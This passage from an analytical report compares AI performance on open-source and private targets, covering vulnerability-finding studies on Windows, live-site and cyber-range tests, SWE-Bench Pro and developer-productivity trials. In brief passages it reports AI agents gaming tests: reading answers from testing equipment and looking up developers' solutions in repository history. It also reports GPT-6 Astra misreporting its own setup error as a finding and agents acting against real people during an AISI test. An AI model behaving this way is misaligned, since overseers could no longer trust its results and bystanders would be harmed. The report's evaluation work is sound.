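The three disk-image components account for 186 of the 248 findings, or 75%. Sessions on these components averaged about nine findings each, compared with about one for sessions on other targets.

The ranking of the models also depends on these three components. GPT-6 Sol found more than twice as many flaws as Claude Opus 5 overall, but each found 17 on the other nine targets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found fewer than Grok 4.7 overall but slightly more on those nine. If Kim and colleagues had left out the disk-image components, they would have reported 62 findings and a tie for first place. Each model had only one session per target, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the findings are concentrated in three components.

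One explanation is that these components contain more flaws. Another is that they suit the way agents work, because an agent can make many damaged disk images and see at once whether the kernel crashes. About 7% of GPT-6 Sol's experiments on these components caused a crash, compared with less than 1% on the other targets.

Microsoft's repairs suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The three components had 40% of the repaired flaws (91 of 228) but 75% of the models' findings. NTFS, the default Windows file system, and Win32k, which handles the graphical interface, had 48 repaired flaws each, but the models made 51 findings in NTFS and only 6 in Win32k. Win32k has over five times as many functions as NTFS, so the same budget covers less of it. Repairs are an imperfect standard too, because they depend on where people have looked.

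The models averaged about 3.0 findings per session across all 84 sessions, but this average depends on the mix of targets. Half of the targets handle file systems or disk images. If file systems, local requests and network traffic counted equally, the average would fall to 2.3. Neither average represents Windows as a whole, because Kim and colleagues did not choose the twelve targets at random. They chose components that ship with Windows and work under its default settings without special hardware, so that the judge could repeat each crash on a fresh virtual machine.

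### Why Windows is unusually readable

Windows is closed-source, but Microsoft publishes symbols for it, which many other vendors don't do for their products. The agents in the main DeepBinary comparison, SLYP, and the models that Xiao and colleagues tested all had these symbols.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the symbols and other aids helped GPT-6 Sol, using a smaller budget of two million tokens per target. The normal setup used Ghidra, a free tool that includes a disassembler and a decompiler. Two other conditions replaced it with the commercial tools IDA Pro and Binary Ninja. The last two kept Ghidra, but one removed the symbols and the other removed the server through which the agent used Ghidra.

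| Condition | Findings across the 12 targets | Change from normal setup | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra with symbols (normal setup) | 70 | – | – |
| IDA Pro with symbols | 85 | +22% | −3% to +93% |
| Binary Ninja with symbols | 87 | +24% | −2% to +100% |
| Ghidra without symbols | 44 | −37% | −54% to −4% |
| No disassembly server | 23 | −67% | −83% to −57% |

The gains from the commercial tools are uncertain, as both intervals include no change. Removing the symbols clearly reduced the number of findings, but the interval for the loss runs from a trivial amount to more than half. Removing the disassembly server caused a larger loss, and its size is better established. Without the server, the agent could still read the processor's instructions through the debugger. The first three results average three passes through the targets, while the two removals had only one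 pass each.

The 37% loss also depends on the choice of targets. All of it occurred in the components that handle file systems and disk images. On the other six targets, GPT-6 Sol found 12% more without symbols, but it found so few flaws there that the interval runs from a 44% loss to a 162% gain. The designers of a benchmark without the file-system components might have found no effect and concluded that symbols hardly matter.

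In SRE-Bench, the strongest models lost much less performance without symbols, possibly because those programs are smaller and the agent has a specific goal. In an open-ended search through thousands of functions, names may help the agent decide where to look. The DeepBinary results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Without symbols, GPT-6 Sol ran about a fifth more experiments per session, but the share that caused a crash was only half as large.

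Some AI systems can find flaws without any symbols. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with conventional program analysis to search stripped binaries for one class of memory flaw. It found 90% of the flaws in a benchmark of known cases, and it also found a new flaw, later assigned a CVE ID, in software from the Apple ecosystem. In one example, Claude Code had a program's source code and still dismissed a flaw that Veritas found in the binary. This shows that having the source doesn't guarantee success, though one example can't show how often such failures happen. Because Veritas was built around one class of flaw, a general agent might do worse without symbols.

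Windows attracts researchers for many of the same reasons that open-source software does. Anyone can run a copy in a virtual machine, and a program can easily detect a kernel crash. Microsoft pays outsiders for reports of flaws, and its regular updates show which flaws it has repaired. Selection for readability also occurs within Windows, where Lee and colleagues included only components whose interface information they could recover, because an agent needs that information to call a component's functions.

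Many closed-source products offer fewer of these advantages. A router's firmware may come without symbols and may run properly only on the maker's hardware. Other vendors encrypt or disguise their code. Some models did much worse on such protected code in SRE-Bench, but neither SLYP's test nor DeepBinary compares protected products with unprotected ones. The closed-source products in these tests are among the more readable ones, so the results may overstate what a model could find in the router. However, the router may still contain easy flaws of a kind that researchers removed from Windows long ago, which could offset this. The results are an even weaker guide to the bank's payment software, because outsiders cannot obtain its binary.

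The two academic studies also lack a matched source-code condition. For Windows, only Microsoft and those it gives access to the source code could run one. The 67% loss without the disassembly server can't replace that comparison, because it compares two ways of working without the source. A large count on Windows shows that models can find real flaws in a commercial binary, but not how many more they would have found with the source code.

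## Live systems seen only from outside

Outsiders cannot obtain the binary of the bank's payment software, but they can usually reach some of the bank's running systems over the internet. An agent that tests such a live system has only black-box access to it. Besides the software, the target includes the bank's configuration, other suppliers' components, staff accounts and passwords, and connections to other machines. The bank may also limit how many requests a visitor can send, record suspicious activity and employ people who respond to alarms.

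On a live system, unlike in a container, one careless command may delete a customer's data or interrupt a service, so an agent also has to judge which actions are safe. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test of this judgement at XBOW, which sells automated security tests of live websites. Models had to decide whether borderline scripts could harm a site. Claude Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.1%, although XBOW had tuned the instructions for it. A model that is better at finding flaws is therefore not necessarily safer to use on a live system.

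Live access can also go wrong in ways testers do not expect. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. These precautions are sensible, but they give testers another reason to prefer simulated networks, which may differ from real ones.

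### Weaknesses that appear in no source code

Suppose an employee of the bank protects a server with a password that anyone could guess. Nobody could find this weakness by reading the server software's source code, because it exists only in the deployment. The same is true if the bank has not installed an available update, because the current source code already contains the fix that the running copy lacks. Ziegler adds that weaknesses can come from configuration, or from combining components that are safe on their own.

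*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying of AI-assisted attacks by criminals and others that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". These reports don't show how common deployment-only weaknesses are, but they suggest that testing source code alone can miss the route an attacker would choose.

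AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) compares several ways of looking for weaknesses in a private target, AISI's own research platform. The two-week exercise used a separate copy of the platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data. In one approach, a coding agent read the platform's private source code. In another, an agent probed the running system on its own. In the last, a security researcher steered a model and approved each action.

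The source review produced the most reports of high or critical flaws, but many were less serious than the model suggested or impossible to exploit. Some problems already had a safeguard elsewhere in the code, which the model had not checked. The source review was the easiest approach to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Both approaches that used the live system found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack combined five independent steps, and one model found it for less than £150 in model costs. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

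AISI also defines the platform's infrastructure in code, so the configuration should have been unusually easy to see in the source review. Yet AISI credits only the two live approaches with this discovery. This is only one exercise, though, and AISI doesn't give a success rate for each approach.

A related government project took the more usual approach of scanning public code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, teams used AI models to scan the public repositories of nine departments and found hundreds of flaws worth repairing. But a scan of public code can't show how each department has set up its systems.

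### XBOW's test with and without source code

Ziegler also reports a more systematic comparison on web applications. XBOW took open-source applications with known flaws and ran a vulnerable version of each as a live site. An agent could take up to 80 actions, such as running a short script, and passed only if it demonstrated a working attack.

Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither model had the source code, and 55% fewer when both did. These figures compare the two models, so they don't show how much the source helped either one. In a hypothetical test with 100 flaws, if Opus 4.6 missed 50 without the source and 30 with it, Mythos Preview would miss 29 and 13.5. Its lead would shrink from 21 flaws to 16.5 even though the percentage reduction grew.

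XBOW also tested the models with one kind of access removed at a time. Mythos Preview did worse without the live site than without the source code, and removing the site lowered other models' performance even more. Models did best with both, because an agent could look for a suspicious passage in the code and then check how the site behaved.

This result complicates the belief that source code is the decisive advantage. It is more surprising because XBOW had chosen flaws that an agent could find from the code alone. The benchmark therefore left out weaknesses that appear only in deployment, where access to the live site should matter most.

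The grading probably explains part of the result. An agent without the live site had to write a working attack it couldn't try, which is hard even for someone who knows where the flaw is. If agents had only needed to locate the flaw, those with source code might have done better. Which kind of access works better may therefore depend on whether the tester wants a list of suspected flaws or proof that an attack works.

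The targets were open source, so a model could have remembered the code or the published flaw even when XBOW withheld the source. Lack of source might therefore reduce a model's performance more on the bank's private code. XBOW also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and Ziegler presents the importance of live access as a reason to buy its product.

Other evidence suggests that agents can find many web flaws without source code. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar tested open-weight models and Anthropic models on 54 web applications, giving them no source code or hints. The open-weight models together solved 52 and the Anthropic models 48. Koyalwar then read the records of 54 failed attempts. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack, and in only one did it fail to find the flaw.

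But these challenges were written for a benchmark, so each agent was guaranteed something to find. Half of the successful runs also departed from the intended route, and several took the answer from the testing equipment instead of the target. The high scores are therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would break into an ordinary company's website.

### FrontierCyber

*FrontierCyber*, a benchmark that the security company Irregular announced in June 2026, extends testing beyond web applications to phones, routers, databases and networks. Each challenge specifies a real system, an objective and a starting position, which includes the agent's tools and budget. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or prescribe a route. For example, an agent that controls an ordinary app on a phone might have to copy a file from the Downloads folder. The agent proves that it succeeded by reporting a hidden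 value that it could learn only by reaching the objective.

This design keeps the system realistic but lets testers compare models. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is, so Irregular has to predict the difficulty from features such as how readable the code is and how thoroughly others have examined it. Real systems also change with every update, so Irregular compares models only on the same dated snapshot of the benchmark. It also tests them at the same time, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

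The announcement contained no scores but promised a fuller report on the challenges, scoring and results. The first scores appeared in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests the company ran with OpenAI.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

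GPT-6 Astra is clearly stronger, but the predicted difficulties are not very reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium ones. The complete failure on Elite challenges may also be based on few cases. If the percentages count the same solved challenges as the totals, at most about 30 of the 226 challenges can be Elite, because with more, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have reached 15% overall.

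Neither publication lists all the challenges or breaks down the results by type of system or by whether the models had source code. Many of the systems that Irregular names, such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL, are open source. The benchmark therefore tests open-source software in realistic use as well as closed products such as phones, and the published totals combine the two.

One of Irregular's examples shows how much configuration can matter. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which confines web pages, so the same attack would not have fully compromised a browser with normal settings. GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

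FrontierCyber doesn't yet penalise an agent for setting off alarms, although Irregular plans to add a penalty. Irregular also has an interest in the benchmark's reputation because, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, OpenAI and Anthropic use the company's tests.

### Simulated company networks

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where agents can attempt a whole attack without endangering anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

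In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed this attack in three of ten attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI results in which a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

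Both ranges contained planted weaknesses and had no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI has few ranges, so it also treats them as weaker evidence than its larger collection of short tasks. When a model gets stuck on a range, it is unclear from the record alone whether the model lacked security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

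AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes some of these limits. It simulates the network of a fictional research company with stronger security and no planted route. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

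*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. The five hours in the headline can't be typical if the median was 15.4. Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this network, but repeating the test on the same network doesn't show how much other networks differ.

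AISI also lists several differences from real organisations. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but nobody who could respond to an attack. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users or legacy systems, and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations do. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models make connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip part of the attack. AISI had accidentally created a deployment-only weakness on a network whose security design NCSC had helped to review.

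Active defenders could reduce attackers' success rates considerably. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)* compared the same simulated networks with and without AI agents that monitored them and responded to intrusions. Attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts without these defenders and in 0% to 55% with them, depending on the scenario. *AgentCyberRange (2026)* found that attacking agents left warning signs when they faced defences and often overlooked less obvious ways in.

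Models' ability to evade defences may also improve more slowly than their other skills. In a separate set of short tasks, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, even though the newer model scored 100% in the other two categories.

Monitoring helps only if it detects the attack. In the exercise on AISI's own platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions. A company that reports only that it has monitoring could have either kind of system.

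### Agents and professionals on a university network

The most detailed field comparison took place on a large university's live computer-science network, with about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses. They also tested existing AI agents and their own agent software, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model can direct several others at once. The professionals and agents received student-level accounts. The researchers counted up to ten hours of work by each person and the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

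Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. One version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, came second overall with nine valid findings. It would have come second on severity alone, but third on technical difficulty or the number of valid findings. A second version, which ran only on GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals. It cost about $18 an hour, compared with $59 for the stronger version and roughly $60 for a professional.

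The people and agents missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious one in a remote-control tool that they operated through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with such pages and missed it. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their modern browsers refused to open its page. The server's age and settings caused this difference, and nobody could have predicted it from a source-code test.

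ARTEMIS also misread network responses. After some failed logins, a server sent it back to the login page with a response that normally signals success, and ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in. Of the stronger version's reports, 82% were valid, compared with 55% of the weaker version's. Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports.

When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found all four at least once. Its main difficulty was knowing what to look for, whereas most of Koyalwar's agents found the right flaw and then failed to exploit it. Target size may explain the difference, since a network of 8,000 machines has many more places to look than a single web application.

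The study also shows that a public benchmark can predict field results poorly. Lin and colleagues compared the three combinations below on the university network and on Cybench, a set of public security-contest tasks.

| Agent software | Model | Cybench tasks solved | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

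With the same model, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost equally on Cybench, but ARTEMIS earned nearly three times as many points on the live network. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but scored slightly lower on the live network. Each combination of agent and model had only one run on the live network, so the small difference between the models there could easily be due to chance.

The conditions were also gentler than in a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched every session and could stop it. The professionals had less time than usual, since most such tests last one or two weeks. The models tested are now old.

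*AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a more recent study by the security companies NetSPI and Synack. They tested 22 combinations of models and agent software on five web applications and compared the results with 425 assessments by people. The human testers led the best agents by 23 percentage points. Both companies sell security testing and benefit from the conclusion that customers still need experts. Five web applications are also a much narrower sample than a university network, so this study does not directly contradict Lin and colleagues' study.

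AI agents have also often struggled with long attacks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of login details and routes between the stages of an attack. The Zero Energy results suggest that the newest models have partly overcome this problem, so older field tests may understate what agents can do now.

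### Predicting results without source code

Source-code tests can help identify strong models, but they may exaggerate the differences between them. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 in XBOW's tests both with and without source code, but by a larger percentage with it. Ziegler considers reading code Mythos Preview's greatest strength. A tester who saw only the source-code result would have picked the better model but probably overestimated its advantage on a live site.

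A source-code score is a much weaker guide to how often a model would break into a live system. In a hypothetical case where 40% of a bank's weaknesses exist only in its deployment, a model that finds 80% of the flaws in the source code might find between 48% and 88% of all the weaknesses. This range assumes that the model would find the code flaws equally well without the source. If not, the lower limit would fall below 48%. Defenders and limits on requests could further reduce the model's success.

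The missing experiment would use private software that no model has seen, run it as a live service, and test the same models with and without its source code. XBOW varied access to source code but used public applications. AISI used a private platform but did not measure success rates, and Lin and colleagues worked on a live network without a source-code condition. For the bank, a high score on open-source code is a good reason to take a model seriously as a possible attacker. A model with a low score could still be a threat, because a guessable password may be enough to let it in.

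## Private company code and everyday work

AI may also help the bank's developers write and maintain its software. They can show a model the source code and explain what they need, so the model doesn't have to reverse-engineer the software or treat it as a black box. But much of the evidence on how useful AI is at work comes from open-source projects, so it could mislead the bank in the same way as the security tests.

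### SWE-bench Pro

The coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) compares public and private code directly. Most of the paper's authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The benchmark's 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history) and form three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | What outsiders can see |
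|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Code, tasks and results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Code only |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from private startups | Results only |

Each task starts from a project's state just before its developers made a real change. The agent reads a description of the change and has to make it. It passes if the tests written for the change succeed and the older tests still do. Deng and colleagues left out very small changes, and the average solution has 107 lines across four files.

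The open-source projects all use "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Secrecy protects code better than a legal deterrent does, so tests on the startup code are less likely to be contaminated.

### Scores on startup code

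In September 2025, the best score on the public tasks was 23.3%, by GPT-5, and the best on the private tasks was 17.8%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Because these scores come from different models, the table compares each model's public score with its own private score. The 2025 scores come from Deng and colleagues, and the 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. The 2026 private scores come from a copy of Scale's private leaderboard made in September by Morph, a company that sells coding tools. The margins in the last column are calculated from the margins of the two scores, assuming every task is independent.

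| Model | Year | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% ± 4.2 | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% ± 4.5 | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% ± 3.4 | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% ± 3.6 | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
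| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The gap between public and private tasks has grown in percentage points but shrunk in relative terms. It averaged 6.3 points for the four models from 2025 and 10.2 for the four from 2026. But the older models also had lower scores on the public tasks, and their success rate was about a third lower on the private ones, compared with about 18% lower for the newer models.

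The ranking also changed between public and private code. GPT-5.4 fell from second of the four models to last, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from last to second. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code but trailed it by 3.7 on private code. That swing is only just larger than chance would easily explain, and it is the most striking of several possible comparisons, so it is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is the better model for private code.

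Subtracting scores from runs with different budgets can overstate the gap between public and private code. Claude Sonnet 4 now has 42.7% on the public leaderboard and 9.1% on the private one, a difference of 33.6 points. But the public score comes from runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page. With a limit of 50 steps and $2, the model scored 17.6% on the same public tasks, and Scale Labs uses such capped scores when it compares the two sets. So about 25 of the 33.6 points probably reflect the budget. The drops of more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in Morph's table may partly have the same cause. For the four newer models in the table above, both scores come from the same agent software.

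None of these models is among the newest. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a public score of 89.9%, but Anthropic measured that with its own agent software. Scale's private leaderboard had no entry for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### What could cause the gap

Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gap between public and private scores. In September 2025 the benchmark was new, so nobody had yet tuned a model to it, but private scores were already lower. The models could still have seen the public repairs during training. Since then, the best score on Scale's leaderboards has risen by 38 points on public tasks and 34 on private ones. Larger budgets and better agent software probably account for part of both increases. Still, if the public gains had come mainly from memorization or tuning, private scores should have risen much less.

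The held-out set could help separate these effects. Its code is public but its tasks are not, so if a model did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, tuning would probably explain the difference. If it did equally well on both but worse on startup code, the more likely explanations would be familiarity with open-source projects or a real difference in difficulty. Scale Labs does not put held-out results on its public leaderboards.

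The startup tasks may simply be more complex than the public ones. Deng and colleagues found that success fell sharply when a change touched more files. But they analyzed only the public set in detail, to avoid leaking private code, so their analysis doesn't show whether startup tasks touch more files.

Success rates also varied from below 10% in some public repositories to above 50% in others. This variation makes the comparison less reliable because it includes only 11 public and 18 private repositories. If the standard deviation between repositories were 15 points, an invented but plausible figure, two groups of these sizes would typically differ by about 6 points by chance alone, and by more than 11 points one time in twenty. The margins in the table don't account for this variation, so they are too narrow. Every model did worse on private code, but this adds little evidence of a general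 difference because all the models were tested on the same repositories.

Programming language could have a similar effect. Models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript. If a model solved 30% of tasks in the first pair of languages and 15% in the second, it would score 24% on a set where 60% of the tasks were in Go or Python, and 19.5% on a set where 30% were. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.1, but it would be unrelated to whether the code was private. Scale could check this by publishing the private results for each language.

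Private tasks may also lack written context, because a startup's engineers may settle changes in a meeting and write little down, whereas open-source developers often discuss them in public. Deng and colleagues had people add a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests expect. GPT-5, run at a higher reasoning setting than in the table, scored 25.9% on the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some solutions may have failed only because they used different function names. Even so, each drop is much larger than the same model's gap in the table, so a modest difference in the quality of the descriptions could have a large effect on scores.

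This also limits what an employer can learn from the private scores. Nobody at a company prepares a checked list of requirements for every task, so an agent working alone might do worse there than in the benchmark. A developer who can answer the agent's questions might make up for that.

Faulty tasks complicate all of these explanations. In the audit that led it to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each one and judged 249 tasks broken, while a separate review with AI agents found 200. In one task, the description specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Overly strict tests like this lower scores, while tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The audit covered only the public set. If the startup tasks have more of the strict tests,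 a model that handles both kinds of code equally well would still score lower on the startup tasks.

Models may also have found some answers during the test. Morph describes a March 2026 report that the benchmark's containers included each project's full history, which let agents look up the developers' own solution. The person who filed the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in 21 of 100 tasks. It isn't clear how much this affected Scale's leaderboards, or whether it helped more on public tasks than private ones.

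Even an exact measurement of the gap for startups might not apply to a bank or a hospital. Early startups tend to have new code and use common tools. A bank may depend on decades-old systems, with internal components that no outsider has seen and rules set by regulators. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark underrepresents Java, C++ and Rust, and banks use a lot of Java. Startups that agree to sell their code to a testing company may also be unusual among startups.

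With those reservations, the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the bias. If GPT-5.4's 15.7-point gap held for all private code, and 80% of the work of interest were on private code, a public-only test would overstate the model's overall success rate by about 12.6 points.

### Trials with open-source developers

A benchmark measures what an agent can do alone, but most employers want to know how much it helps their staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this in a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. According to Fortune, the developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

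That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

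Becker and colleagues regard these estimates as unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

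For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten would be 21.5%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but it can't correct for the missing ones because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit.

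Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If they mostly abandoned the longest tasks, the completed ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more reluctant to work without AI.

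Becker and colleagues conclude that the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate, though how much larger is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found an overall speed-up of 6% in the data, which rose to 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up and does not offer the 20% figure as a best guess. Selection therefore made AI look less useful in this trial, while in SWE-bench Pro, choosing only public code seems to make it look more capable.

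METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit over working without AI. The design also replaces one selection problem with another, since the researchers picked a single task with an outcome that is easy to measure.

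Asking people directly produces much higher figures. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents put the value of their work with AI at 2 times what it would otherwise have been, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, gave the lowest figures of any group. In a separate analysis of 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times for seven of its technical staff. It used an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken without help, and treats the result as a soft upper bound on the real benefit. People tend to give AI the tasks that suit it best, so this method has the opposite bias to the trial, where participants held such tasks back.

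### Evidence from inside companies

Researchers who use company records don't need to recruit volunteers willing to work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from a company that tracks software teams' work, covering 300 million events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

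Both simple coding assistants and more independent agents increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With agents, the delay came from code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A trial that times one developer on one task could miss the extra review time, because it falls on colleagues. For the bank, where a faulty change to payment software could be expensive, review might limit output even more.

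Chen and Stratton cover far more private work than METR's trials, but their study is not randomised. Firms decide when to adopt AI, and those that expect to benefit most may adopt it first. Customers of a tracking service may also manage their developers differently from other firms. If a randomised trial inside companies found the same result, the two studies together would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

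Outsiders can seldom check evidence from inside a company, even when an independent group collects it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders used the same criteria as for an employee, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra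 led with an average of 65%.

A score of 65% does not mean the model saved 65% of the work, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output, and someone would have had to find the mistakes first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

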